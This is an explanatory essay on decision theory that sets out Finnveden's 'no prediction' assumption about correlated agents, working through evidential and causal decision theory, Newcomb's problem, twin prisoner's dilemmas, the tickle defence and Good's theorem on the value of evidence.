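# The "no prediction" assumption about correlated agents, and what changes without it

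## Two ways your choice can be linked to someone else's

In decision theory, the "no prediction" assumption is a simplifying premise about agents who reason alike. It holds that nothing another agent can observe correlates with your choice, except that agent's own choice and its effects. Lukas Finnveden introduced it in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (2023) to isolate one kind of cooperation. Two people who cannot talk, trade or punish each other may still have a reason to help each other, if each takes their own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Several conclusions depend on this assumption, including whom such people should help, what they should want to find out, and what sort of agent they should put in charge of their later choices.

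### A game with one dollar at stake

Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms. Each can pay $1, in which case the other receives $3, or keep the dollar. Each cares only about their own money, and they will never deal with each other again. Their gains and losses look like this, with Alice's first:

| | Bob pays | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice pays** | $2, $2 | −$1, $3 |
| **Alice keeps** | $3, −$1 | $0, $0 |

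If Bob pays, Alice gets $3 by keeping her dollar and $2 by paying. If Bob keeps his, she gets nothing by keeping hers and loses $1 by paying. Keeping is a dollar better either way, so in game theory terms it *dominates* paying. The same is true for Bob. Yet if both keep their dollars for this reason, they get nothing, when they could have had $2 each by paying.

Game theorists call any game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such puzzles at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about two prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists. The argument for keeping the dollar requires Alice to know only her own payoffs, not what Bob wants or whether he is rational.

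### Good news and good effects

Now suppose that Bob is a near-copy of Alice. He has her habits of thought and faces the same decision, and she is 90 percent confident that he will do whatever she does. Two theories of rational choice differ on this case.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would lead you to expect the best outcome if you learned you had performed it. If Alice learned that she had paid, she would infer that Bob had probably paid too, and she would expect 0.9 × $3 − $1 = $1.70. If she learned that she had kept her dollar, she would infer that Bob had probably kept his, and she would expect 0.1 × $3 = $0.30, so she pays if she follows EDT.

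Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act you expect to cause the best outcome. Let *q* be the probability that Bob pays. He is in another room and nothing Alice does can affect him, so she must use the same *q* for both of her options. Her expected payoff is 3*q* − 1 dollars if she pays and 3*q* dollars if she keeps her dollar. Keeping it is better by a dollar for every value of *q*, so a CDT agent keeps the dollar even against a perfect copy of itself.

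For causal theorists, a good decision aims at good outcomes and not at signs of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses a prisoner's dilemma between "psychological twins" in these terms: cooperating there is "auspicious but not efficacious". A medical example brings out the worry about EDT. Imagine that smoking is harmless, and that a gene causes both the taste for smoking and cancer. Lighting a cigarette would then be bad news about your genes, and in a toy calculation in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, smoking has an evidential expected utility of −7 against −2 for abstaining. An EDT agent with those beliefs gives up a pleasure that does no harm. (A smoker who already feels the craving may have had all the bad news there is, in which case the cigarette adds none. The example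 needs beliefs on which it does add some.)

One argument for EDT is that it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, not an account of causation, which some philosophers have thought too obscure to build on. Another is that copies who pay each other leave with $2, while copies who don't pay get nothing. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) made a similar argument by imagining an exact double in another half of the universe. If you want a bird killed there, you need only throw a stone at the corresponding bird here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and granted that it isn't true causation, but thought it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

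Philosophers have not settled the dispute. The no-prediction assumption matters mostly to people who take the evidential side, at least for the sake of argument, because a CDT agent in the one-dollar game keeps the dollar no matter how much Bob resembles her.

### How strong the link must be

Ninety percent was an arbitrary figure. To find out how much resemblance Alice needs, Finnveden defines a quantity for the link between two agents A and B:

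d(B|A) = p(B does x′ given A does x) − p(B does x′ given A does y)

Alice can do x or y, say paying or keeping. Bob's *analogous action*, x′, is the act in his situation that corresponds to x in hers, so her doing x is evidence that he does x′. The probabilities come from Alice's *prior*, which is what she believes before the observations in question. Her *acausal influence* on Bob, d, is how much more likely she thinks he is to do x′ if she does x than if she doesn't, with no causal link between the two acts. It ranges from 0 (no influence) to 1 (complete influence). Since d describes Alice's beliefs, Bob may assign a different value to his influence on her.

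To derive the condition for paying, let p₁ be the probability that Bob pays given that Alice pays, and p₀ the probability that he pays given that she keeps.

- If Alice pays, she expects 3p₁ − 1 dollars.
- If she keeps, she expects 3p₀ dollars.
- Paying is therefore better by 3(p₁ − p₀) − 1, which is 3d − 1.

So an EDT agent pays when d is greater than one third. With the near-copy, d is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the advantage of paying is 3 × $0.80 − $1 = $1.40, which is the difference between the $1.70 and $0.30 found above.

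Only d, the difference between the two probabilities, matters. Suppose Alice is 95 percent sure that Bob will pay because he is generous, and would be just as sure whether or not she paid. Then d is zero and she keeps her dollar, even though she expects Bob to pay. Now suppose she thinks Bob will pay with probability 0.4 if she pays and 0.05 if she doesn't. He will probably keep his money either way, but d is 0.35, so paying leaves her five cents better off on average.

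### Deciding before or after you learn

Agents also differ in which beliefs they use to make decisions. An *updateful* agent uses its beliefs as updated by what it has learned. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best under its prior beliefs, even when later information makes that policy look bad.

A small change to the one-dollar game separates them. Suppose a coin toss will decide which player gets the chance to pay, the other will have nothing to send, and Alice is sure Bob will follow the same policy she does. Before the toss, the policy "pay if I win" gives her an even chance of losing $1 or receiving $3, for an expected gain of $1. After the toss, Alice learns that she has won. Bob now has nothing to send her, so an updateful Alice keeps her dollar, but an updateless Alice still pays because she follows the policy that was best before the toss. Finnveden describes a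 case with the same structure, in which two agents each start with a 50 percent chance of acquiring power and can strike a deal only before they learn which of them has it.

### Similarity and prediction

The number d doesn't show where the correlation comes from. Finnveden points to two possible sources in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and they require quite different accounts of Bob.

One way your choice can be linked to someone else's is through similarity. Alice thinks Bob is weighing the same considerations in much the same way, so if they lead her to pay, they will probably lead him to pay too. Bob doesn't need any information about Alice's choice, or any opinion about it beyond what his own choice suggests to him. Leslie's double is an extreme case, out of reach in the other half of the universe.

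The other source is prediction. Bob has some information about what Alice will do, perhaps from her earlier games or a brain scan, and acts on it. Say his forecasts are right nine times in ten, and he pays if and only if he forecasts that she will pay. Then p₁ is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.1, as with the near-copy, although this Bob may think nothing like Alice. Here, a *predictor* is any agent that has information correlated with your choice and acts on it.

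The philosopher David Gauthier called players "transparent" if others can see their intentions completely. Nobody thinks humans are like that, but we predict each other well enough to count as at least "translucent", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. However, the arithmetic leaves out why Bob would reward a forecast of payment. Once he has made the forecast, he could keep his own dollar regardless and be a dollar richer. Something has to hold him to his rule, such as a reputation, a binding commitment, or, if the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, his own code.

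### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle about prediction, avoids this gap by making the predictor's response part of the rules. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that you would take both.

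Let *a* be the probability that the forecast is right, the same whichever choice you make. For an EDT agent:

- Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*a*.
- Taking both is worth 1,000,000(1 − *a*) + 1,000.

The first sum is larger when 2,000,000*a* exceeds 1,001,000, so an EDT agent takes one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, barely better than chance. At 95 percent accuracy, the expected payoff is $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both. A CDT agent takes both boxes at any accuracy, because the money is already in place and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone.

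The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the case for taking both boxes with an imaginary friend who can see inside the opaque box and wants you to end up rich. She would advise you to take both whether the opaque box is full or empty, so you know her advice without hearing it. People who take one box reply that they nearly always get a million. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, more philosophers favoured taking both boxes (39 percent of 1,071) than taking one (31 percent), and the gap was wider among the 48 decision theorists in that group (73 percent to 21 percent).

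### Are these really two links?

There is a serious argument that the two links are the same. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each player. He removed the parts of Newcomb's story that he considered inessential. The prediction needn't come before your choice, so long as your choice can't affect it. Nobody even needs to make a prediction, so long as your million depends on the outcome of some process that could have warranted one. Watching a replica of you face the same decision would be such a process, and the most readily available replica is your fellow prisoner, who is in the same predicament. Lewis would take both boxes and would also refuse to cooperate with a twin, and he considered these the same position.

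Lewis takes the average of two probabilities, that the replica matches you given one choice and that it matches you given the other. He shows that the two decision theories conflict once this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the smaller prize divided by the larger. That threshold is 0.5005 for prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, and two thirds for prizes of $1 and $3. Since the average equals (1 + d)/2, his condition is that d exceeds *r*, which in the one-dollar game means 3d > 1. So for someone facing one choice, with the conditional probabilities already fixed, it makes no difference whether the other party is a lookalike or a forecaster.

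Whether the link is similarity or prediction matters once you can act before choosing. In the week before you meet Newcomb's predictor, you could cultivate a firm disposition to take one box. The predictor would detect it and put in the million, so your preparation would *cause* you to be rich, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a causal theorist can approve of it. Alice can't influence Bob this way, because he is a near-copy who observes nothing about her. If she trains herself to be a dependable payer, her training is at most evidence that he has trained himself too, and it may instead make her less like him. So the right choice today can be the same under similarity and prediction, while what you should learn, reveal or become beforehand can differ.

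The no-prediction assumption removes the link through prediction but keeps the link through similarity. Bob can resemble Alice to any degree, but he can't observe anything that correlates with her choice, except his own choice and its effects.

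## What the assumption says and what it rules out

Finnveden states the assumption as an equation about Alice's beliefs. Let O be anything Bob can observe, apart from his own choice and whatever that choice causes. Let X and Y be any two acts open to Alice. The assumption is that

p_A(O given X) = p_A(O given Y)

where p_A stands for Alice's prior. Alice thinks Bob is exactly as likely to observe O whichever act she performs, so by her lights O can't help him tell which act it was. The condition applies to every pair of agents in both directions, so a matching equation holds for Bob's prior and the things Alice can observe.

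### The clauses

The words "any two acts" matter when Alice has more than two options. Suppose she could also send $2, and Bob hears a rumour that bears only on whether she will do that. The rumour would satisfy the equation when paying $1 is compared with keeping it, but violate it when either act is compared with sending $2. If the equation holds for every pair of acts, O has the same probability given each act, which is also its overall probability. O is therefore statistically independent of Alice's choice.

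"Anything Bob can observe" includes combinations of observations. For example, someone who knows whether Alice will pay or keep could toss a fair coin and write Bob a note. The note reads "match" if the coin lands heads and Alice will pay, or if it lands tails and she will keep, and otherwise reads "no match". Bob learns nothing about Alice from the coin alone or from the note alone, since "match" has a probability of one half whether she pays or keeps. But if he sees both, he knows what she will do. The condition excludes this arrangement because seeing both counts as an observation.

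The assumption has to exempt Bob's own choice, or it would remove the link it is meant to isolate. If O were "Bob pays", the equation would make Bob equally likely to pay whether Alice pays or keeps, so d would be 0. The assumption must also exempt the effects of his choice, since a dollar missing from Bob's wallet is as good a sign of what Alice did as his decision to send it.

The condition also rules out Bob observing the effects of Alice's choice. Read literally, it prevents him from seeing her $3 arrive even after both have chosen. This seems harmless in a one-shot game, because only observations he can still act on matter, and by then he has nothing left to decide.

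The condition depends on Alice's probabilities, which may be wrong. It holds if she is certain that brain scans are noise, even if Bob has a scan of her and can read it well, and it fails if she believes he has an accurate scan when he has none.

### Similar algorithms

The equation limits what Bob can see, but not where the correlation between the two choices comes from. Alice could have a prior in which her paying is evidence that a stranger with nothing in common with her also pays, and an EDT agent with that prior might pay for that reason. Finnveden therefore adds the premise that choices correlate only because the agents believe they might be following similar algorithms, and so are likely to take analogous actions. He expects that his results would fail for arbitrary priors with unjustified correlations.

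This premise doesn't follow from the equation. Suppose hot weather makes everyone less generous, and neither Alice nor Bob can tell how hot it is. Their choices are correlated, and Bob observes nothing that bears on Alice's choice, but the correlation comes from the weather and not from the way they reason.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives "similar algorithms" a more exact, mathematical meaning. It models agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in their world, and counts two agents as similar if their policies share information. In one version, this means that a joint description of the two agents' programs can be shorter than two separate descriptions. Such similarity can come from a common origin, as with organisms that share genes or AI systems built on the same base model, or from agents independently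 arriving at the same solution to a task.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent whose prior favours simple universes will always expect some shared information between its own policy and its surroundings, because a universe of similar agents is simpler to describe. This partly answers the worry about unjustified correlations, since some correlation follows from a general preference for simplicity. But the proof doesn't show that the correlation is large, and Alice needs a d of more than one third. These agents also don't generally satisfy the no-prediction condition, because they interact over time and what one observes can be evidence of what another will do next.

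### A report that predicts nothing

Suppose people are either kind or mean. Alice and Bob are certain to be the same type, but neither knows which, and both types are equally likely. Kind people pay in the one-dollar game 90 percent of the time, and mean people pay 10 percent of the time. Given their type, Alice's and Bob's choices are independent.

- If Alice pays, the probability that they are kind rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so Bob pays with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
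- If she keeps her dollar, it falls to 0.1, so Bob pays with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Her influence d is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, and paying leaves her 3 × $0.64 − $1 = $0.92 better off on average.

Suppose Bob can read a report from an old schoolteacher that correctly gives their type. Under Alice's prior, the probability that the report reads "kind" is 0.9 if she pays and 0.1 if she keeps. This violates the condition, although nobody is predicting anyone's choice and the teacher may never have heard of the game. Because the condition is an exact equality, even a weakly informative report violates it. If the teacher is right only 60 percent of the time, the two probabilities are 0.58 and 0.42.

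Finnveden concedes that the assumption's name might be slightly misleading. He wants to exclude direct observations of what an agent does, and any other observation that the agent believes correlates with what it does.

The example also shows why it matters that the condition uses Alice's prior. If she reads the report and learns that both of them are kind, she will be certain that Bob's copy reads "kind", whether or not she pays. Her updated beliefs satisfy the equation, but she now thinks Bob will pay with probability 0.9 whatever she does, so d is zero.

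Some reports about similarity do satisfy the condition. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Alice and Bob share one randomly drawn type or each get their own, and the report gives only the result of the toss. Bob learns how closely their choices are linked, but not what either of them will choose. The probability of each report is one half whether Alice pays or keeps. Finnveden has this kind of evidence in mind when he imagines a button Alice could press to learn whether Bob's algorithm is similar to hers or very different.

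The assumption fits best when the agents already know why they are alike but don't yet know where their shared reasoning will lead. It fits badly when the correlation comes from a hidden trait, because something other than their choices might reveal the trait. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus) describes two criminals who have worked together for years and whose beliefs remain "entangled" after the police put them in separate cells. Shared memories that both have already taken into account are part of the prior, so they are compatible with the assumption. But if one of them privately remembers his partner wavering on an earlier job, he has observed something that correlates with the partner's choice, which the assumption rules out.

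### Bob notices which way he is leaning

People often have some sense of what they will do before they decide. Suppose Bob notices that he is inclined to pay. The inclination is neither his choice nor an effect of it, so neither exemption covers it. But if he reasons as Alice does, his inclination is evidence of hers, and Alice must think he is more likely to notice this inclination if she pays. Taken literally, the condition fails for any two similar agents who are aware of their own deliberation.

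A related argument in philosophy is the "tickle" defence of EDT, which *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) traces to Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey. A tickle is a feeling, like the smoker's craving, that reliably signals a hidden state, so you learn nothing more about that state by acting on the feeling. Eells argued that a reflective agent always knows her own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge works like a tickle. If a hidden cause can affect her choice only through those beliefs and desires, then once she knows them, she learns nothing more about the cause from her choice. Jeffrey applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. He thought that by the end of deliberation, you know nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as you will after acting. If he is right, Alice's d shrinks towards zero as she deliberates, and EDT, like CDT, recommends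 that she keep her dollar.

Brian Skyrms objected that deliberation might never get that far. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the agent grows more inclined towards whichever act currently has the higher expected value, while her acts provide weaker evidence about the boxes as she becomes surer of what she will do. Applied to the one-dollar game, the model can make Alice more inclined to pay until d falls to one third, where the two acts have the same expected value. She is then stuck, nearly sure that she should pay but unable to settle on it. Huttegger replies that a careful agent has no reason to stop deliberating there. In his model, the correlation keeps weakening for as long as the agent deliberates, and she always ends up taking both boxes.

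Huttegger restricts this claim to agents whose choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they endorse. If Alice thinks something else also influences her, introspection may leave part of the correlation in place. Lewis had similarly objected that the tickle defence works only for fully rational agents. Someone who can't tell how strong her desires are until she acts may still face a Newcomb problem.

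For agents linked by similarity, d depends largely on whether they share the steps between noticing their leanings and acting. Suppose Alice and Bob always lean the same way, and each follows the leaning nine times in ten. If their departures from it are independent, d is zero once Alice knows the leaning, just as it was once she knew their type. But if they are near-copies, and any second thoughts that change Bob's mind would change Alice's too, her paying still guarantees that he pays, and d is 1.

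Spohn and colleagues suggest a way to keep introspection out of the condition. They treat a player's state of mind as part of the pattern that links the players, and deny that being aware of that state is like having private access to a weather report. One could therefore extend the exemption for Bob's choice to the deliberation that produces it. But Finnveden's proof that learning preserves influence on average relies on the equation, so with this extension it wouldn't cover what Bob infers from his own leanings.

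### Bob simulates Alice

Now suppose that Bob has a complete description of Alice and runs an exact simulation of her before he decides. This is the largest possible violation of the condition, because Bob observes the simulation's output, which is "pay" with probability 1 if Alice pays and 0 if she keeps. It is also, in one sense, the most extreme form of similarity, since a computation identical to Alice's takes place in Bob's room. Lewis would have seen no important difference between simulating Alice and being similar to her, because he regarded the fellow prisoner as simply the most available replica.

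The exemption for Bob's own choice doesn't apply, because he still has to decide how to respond to the output. If he pays exactly when the simulated Alice pays, d is 1. If he keeps his dollar regardless, d is 0. If he pays only when she keeps hers, d is −1, which is outside the range from 0 to 1 that Finnveden uses for similar agents. But if Bob is himself a copy of Alice, running the computation is making the choice, so he can't see the output first and then act differently.

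This is also how simulation differs from introspection. Suppose Bob notices that he is leaning towards paying, infers that Alice probably is too, and decides to take advantage of her by keeping his dollar. If Alice is similar enough, she is having the same second thoughts about him. But when Bob responds to a simulation of Alice, he is doing something she isn't, because she has no simulation of him. Introspection violates the condition as written but can leave cooperation through similarity intact, while simulation brings in the kind of cooperation Finnveden set out to exclude.

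Treutlein (2023) makes much the same distinction in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that agents who never interact can benefit from promoting one another's values, because their decisions are correlated. Treutlein introduces it using the example of two artificial agents with identical source code that play a prisoner's dilemma and cannot affect each other. He reserves "acausal trade" for agents who reach an agreement by simulating one another, although he sees important parallels between that and ECL.

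Some cases fall in between. To guess what Alice will do, Bob may ask himself what he would do in her place, much as the agents of Meulemans and colleagues can use their models of themselves to predict others. In a symmetric game, he is already trying to answer that question, so his guess is just part of his deliberation. If he faces a different decision from Alice's, his guess is a rough simulation of her that he can respond to as he likes.

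### Causal isolation

Agents who can't affect each other may still be able to predict each other, so they don't automatically satisfy the assumption. Suppose two space probes from the same factory have travelled in opposite directions until no signal can pass between them, and each carries a copy of the other's program. Each can still find out what the other will do by running the copy.

The mistake, which Spohn and colleagues call a fallacy, is to infer that two things are uncorrelated because neither causes the other. They appeal to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. Here the common cause is the factory, which produced both the program in one probe and the copy in the other.

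The assumption also doesn't require Alice and Bob to be isolated from each other. They could exchange letters for years, as long as Alice would write the same letters whether or not she was going to pay. So knowing that agents in distant parts of the universe can't reach each other doesn't settle whether the assumption holds for them.

### Independent choices

Game theorists often make an independence assumption of their own. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. To check whether she could do better, Alice holds Bob's strategy fixed. *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice* (2017) places this independence at the core of the definition, and adds that agents' actions can depend on each other in ways other than causation. By holding Bob's strategy fixed, Alice in effect sets d to zero, so the only Nash equilibrium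 of the one-dollar game is for both players to keep their dollars.

The no-prediction assumption restricts what Bob observes, but d can still be as high as 1. Spohn and colleagues study an equilibrium concept that suits such cases. In a *dependency equilibrium*, each player's act has the highest expected payoff conditional on the player choosing it, and players may believe that their choices are correlated. Suppose Alice is sure that Bob will pay if she does, and thinks he would pay with probability at most two thirds if she kept her dollar. Paying is then worth $2 to her and keeping is worth at most $3 × ⅔ = $2, so she can't do better by keeping. If Bob has matching beliefs, mutual payment is a dependency equilibrium.

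Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, from 1974, also links the players' choices, but typically in a way that violates the no-prediction assumption. For example, if your traffic light is red, you can infer that the driver on the other road has a green light and will go. You have observed something that correlates with the other driver's choice, even though the light isn't a forecast. Signals like this can't produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because whatever signal Alice receives, she still gains a dollar by keeping.

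### Probabilities for one's own acts

The assumption's name also makes it easy to confuse with the thesis that you can't rationally assign probabilities to your own options while you are deliberating about them. Several philosophers, including Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, have held this thesis, usually summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Hájek argues against it in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. If you are weighing two job offers and the dean at one university raises your salary by $10,000, he points out, it would be natural to think yourself more likely to accept that offer than before, even though you are still making up your mind.

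The thesis restricts what Alice may believe about her own choice, whereas the no-prediction assumption restricts what Bob can observe. Supporters of the thesis accept that other people can predict you, so Bob could have a perfect forecast even if the thesis is true. And Alice can think that she will probably pay even if the no-prediction assumption holds.

However, the thesis seems to leave d undefined. Textbooks define the probability that Bob pays given that Alice pays as the probability that both pay divided by the probability that Alice pays. Under the thesis, Alice can't assign the latter probability while she deliberates. Hájek rejects the textbook definition. He argues that even if you assign no probability to a proposition, its probability given itself should be 1, so conditional probabilities can exist without unconditional ones. If he is right, a supporter of the thesis can still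 let Alice use the conditional probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 from the near-copy case, and she can calculate that d is 0.8 without any opinion about what she will do. Finnveden's equation also still makes sense, because it compares only conditional probabilities.

But Alice would have to give up her opinion about how likely Bob is to pay, because it would imply a probability for her own act. If *t* is the probability that she pays, the probability that Bob pays is 0.9*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*), or 0.1 + 0.8*t*. So if she thought he would pay with probability 0.58, *t* would have to be 0.6. Hájek uses a similar case about twins to show that the thesis also rules out probabilities for events other than one's own acts. An EDT agent can do without a probability that Bob pays, but a CDT agent needs one in games where neither act dominates the other.

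## What learning does to influence

Alice can eliminate another agent's influence over her just by taking her own choice into account. In one of Finnveden's examples, a third player, Carol, thinks her own choice is evidence about Alice's. Alice wants to know how strong this link is, because it affects whether she should help Carol, so she updates Carol's prior on what she herself knows. Suppose Alice already knows that she will pay. Then the probability that she pays is 1 whether Carol pays or keeps her dollar, so Carol's influence is 1 − 1 = 0. If Alice knows that she will keep her dollar, Carol's influence is 0 − 0 = 0.

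This happens however alike the two are, so Alice can tell in advance that the update will reduce Carol's influence to zero. If everyone updated this way, nobody would see a reason to pay, and all would lose the gains from paying each other. Other evidence is less destructive. A report on how similarly two people reason might raise or lower their influence, and they can't tell beforehand which.

### Evidence that preserves influence on average

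Finnveden proves that under the no-prediction assumption, such evidence leaves influence unchanged on average. To apply his proof to Alice's influence on Bob, let x, y, x′ and Alice's prior be as before. Let e be the result of any observation by Bob that the assumption covers, and let Σ be the sum over all possible results.

1. By definition, d(x′|x) = p(x′|x) − p(x′|y).
2. The probability that Bob does x′ is an average of its probabilities given each result, weighted by how likely each result is. So p(x′|x) = Σ p(e|x) p(x′|x,e), and p(x′|y) = Σ p(e|y) p(x′|y,e).
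3. Under the assumption, p(e|x) and p(e|y) both equal p(e). Putting p(e) into the two sums and subtracting gives d(x′|x) = Σ p(e) [p(x′|x,e) − p(x′|y,e)].
4. The expression in brackets is d(x′|x,e), Alice's influence given e. So d(x′|x) = Σ p(e) d(x′|x,e).

For example, when a fair coin decides whether Alice and Bob share a type, d is 0.64 if they do and 0 if they don't. Before they learn the result, d is 0.32. Learning it moves d up or down by 0.32, with equal probability.

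Based on this proof, Finnveden suggests a rule for Alice's estimates of other people's influence over her. Under the no-prediction assumption, she can update on anything that isn't causally downstream of her own act. He offers the rule as a guess, and the proof only partly supports it, because the proof rules out a predictable loss of influence but not other harms that an update could do.

One gap is that the average uses the probabilities of the agent whose influence is in question, and other agents may not share them. Suppose Alice thinks a test is equally likely to show that she has complete influence over Bob or none, so her prior d is 0.5. If Bob thinks the test has only a 10 percent chance of showing complete influence, he expects her d after the test to average 0.1. Bob therefore expects updating on the test to lower her influence on average, while Alice expects no average change.

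The proof also covers only the choice Alice makes before she sees the evidence, e. Finnveden distinguishes the influence of that choice, given e, from the influence of a choice she makes after seeing e. By then she is in a situation that Bob may not share, so she may learn little about his choice from her own, whatever the evidence was.

The rule fails without the assumption. A scan of Bob's brain from last week isn't an effect of what he does today, so the rule permits updating on it. But if the scan reveals what he will do, updating on it fixes his choice and ends Alice's influence, just as updating on the choice itself would. The assumption prevents this by ruling out Bob having such a scan, since it would correlate with Alice's choice as well as his.

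### When the evidence depends on Alice's choice

Finnveden doesn't work out what happens to the formula without the assumption, but the derivation is short. Take the two sums from step 2, where the assumption hasn't yet come in. Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract Σ p(e|y) p(x′|x,e). Rearranging gives

d(x′|x) = Σ p(e|y) d(x′|x,e) + Σ p(x′|x,e) [p(e|x) − p(e|y)]

The sum before the plus sign is *remaining influence*, the average influence Alice still has once she takes e into account. The sum after it is *influence through observation*. Each of its terms is the difference Alice's act makes to a result's probability, multiplied by Bob's probability of doing x′ given that result and x. Under the no-prediction assumption, her act doesn't change any result's probability, so influence through observation is zero and remaining influence equals d.

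At the other extreme, suppose Bob copies a signal that matches Alice's act 90 percent of the time, whichever act it is. As with the forecasts that were right nine times in ten, her prior d is 0.8. But once the signal is fixed, Bob copies it whatever Alice does, so her remaining influence is 0. Influence through observation is 1 × (0.9 − 0.1) + 0 × (0.1 − 0.9) = 0.8. If Alice updates on the signal, her influence falls from 0.8 to 0, whether the signal is "pay" or "keep".

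Most real cases would fall in between. Suppose Bob copies the signal half the time. The other half, he ignores it and decides as a near-copy of Alice, matching her choice 90 percent of the time. Her prior d is still 0.8. If the signal reads "pay", he pays with probability 0.95 if she pays and 0.55 if she keeps. If it reads "keep", the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05. Either way, her influence after seeing the signal is 0.4, which is more than one third, so she still pays in the one-dollar game.

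When similarity and observation work together, there is no unique way to divide their combined influence. Suppose Bob always leans the way Alice chooses, but pays only if he leans towards paying and a signal that is right 90 percent of the time says she will pay. Then d is 0.9, because he pays with probability 0.9 if she pays and never if she keeps. The formula counts 0.1 of this as remaining influence and 0.8 as influence through observation. Weighting remaining influence by p(e|x) instead of p(e|y) would be just as legitimate, and would give the same total but count all of it as remaining influence.

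The formula also holds whether or not Bob reacts to e. In the shared-type example, an accurate report on the type accounts for all of Alice's 0.64, although Bob pays because of the type rather than the report.

Small violations of the assumption have little effect. If e has only two possible results, influence through observation can't be larger than the difference Alice's act makes to the probability of either one, so a signal that is right 55 percent of the time can carry an influence of at most 0.1. In the shared-type example, a report that is right 60 percent of the time reduces her influence only from 0.64 to 0.63. But Bob could learn a lot about Alice from many weak, independent signals.

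### Good's theorem

If Bob copies the 90 percent signal, an EDT Alice would rather not see it. If she doesn't look, she pays and expects $1.70, as with the near-copy. If she looks, she will keep her dollar whatever she sees, so she expects $0.30. She would give up to $1.40 to avoid seeing it, provided the signal is equally accurate about people who look.

This conflicts with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, within the standard decision theory of Leonard Savage, a rational agent never does worse in expectation by making a free observation before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

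Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bet that wins you $1 if the horse Red Rum wins and loses you $1 if he doesn't. You think he has a 60 percent chance of winning, so the bet is worth 20 cents to you. A tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and you would put the horse's chances at 80 percent after the good tip and 40 percent after the bad one. If you listen first, you will bet only after the good tip, and you expect to gain 0.5 × $0.60 = $0.30.

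Good's proof generalises this. Let V(a,e) be the expected utility of act a given the result e.

- If you choose now, you get the largest value of Σ p(e) V(a,e) that any single act can give.
- If you look first, you get Σ p(e) max V(a,e), where "max" picks the best act for each result.

For each result, the best act is at least as good as any act you could have chosen in advance, so looking first is, on average, at least as good as choosing without looking.

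Besides free information, the theorem requires that looking not affect anything the success of your acts depends on, and that you be sure you will update correctly and then choose the best act. Ahmed and Salow argue that even with these conditions, the theorem isn't a platitude. Suppose you glance at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions, and you can tell its position only to within one step. If it points to 53, your evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those are even. Wherever the hand points, the glance makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" look more likely. If bets on odd and even each cost 60 cents and pay $1, a glance will lead you to buy the losing one.

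### Newcomb's problem with the contents in view

For EDT, the theorem fails even if observation is exact. Skyrms shows this in *The Value of Knowledge* by adding a free look inside the opaque box to Newcomb's problem. The agent is warned that the forecasts are just as accurate for people who get this offer. Once the agent knows the contents, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever they are, so even an EDT agent takes both.

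But before looking, an EDT agent treats its own future two-boxing as evidence that the opaque box is empty. At 95 percent accuracy, it expects $51,000 if it looks, because it will then take both boxes, and $950,000 if it takes the opaque box without looking. So it refuses the offer to look. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a version in which the experimenters will show you the contents unless you pay them $1. An EDT agent pays the dollar, and on these figures it would pay up to $899,000.

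The flaw in applying Good's proof here is that it uses the same p(e) for choosing now and for looking first. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, identifies two conditions that EDT needs to rescue the result:

- Each possible result must be equally likely whether the agent looks first or takes any given act without looking.
- Once the result and the act are fixed, looking must make no further difference to how likely each outcome is.

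Newcomb's problem violates the condition on results, because the opaque box is probably full if you take it without looking and probably empty if you look. That condition has the same form as Finnveden's equation, which requires evidence to be equally likely whichever act an agent chooses. Finnveden restricts what *other* agents observe, while in Good's theorem the agent makes the observation herself. But the contents of the box are evidence about your choice only because a predictor had evidence about it first.

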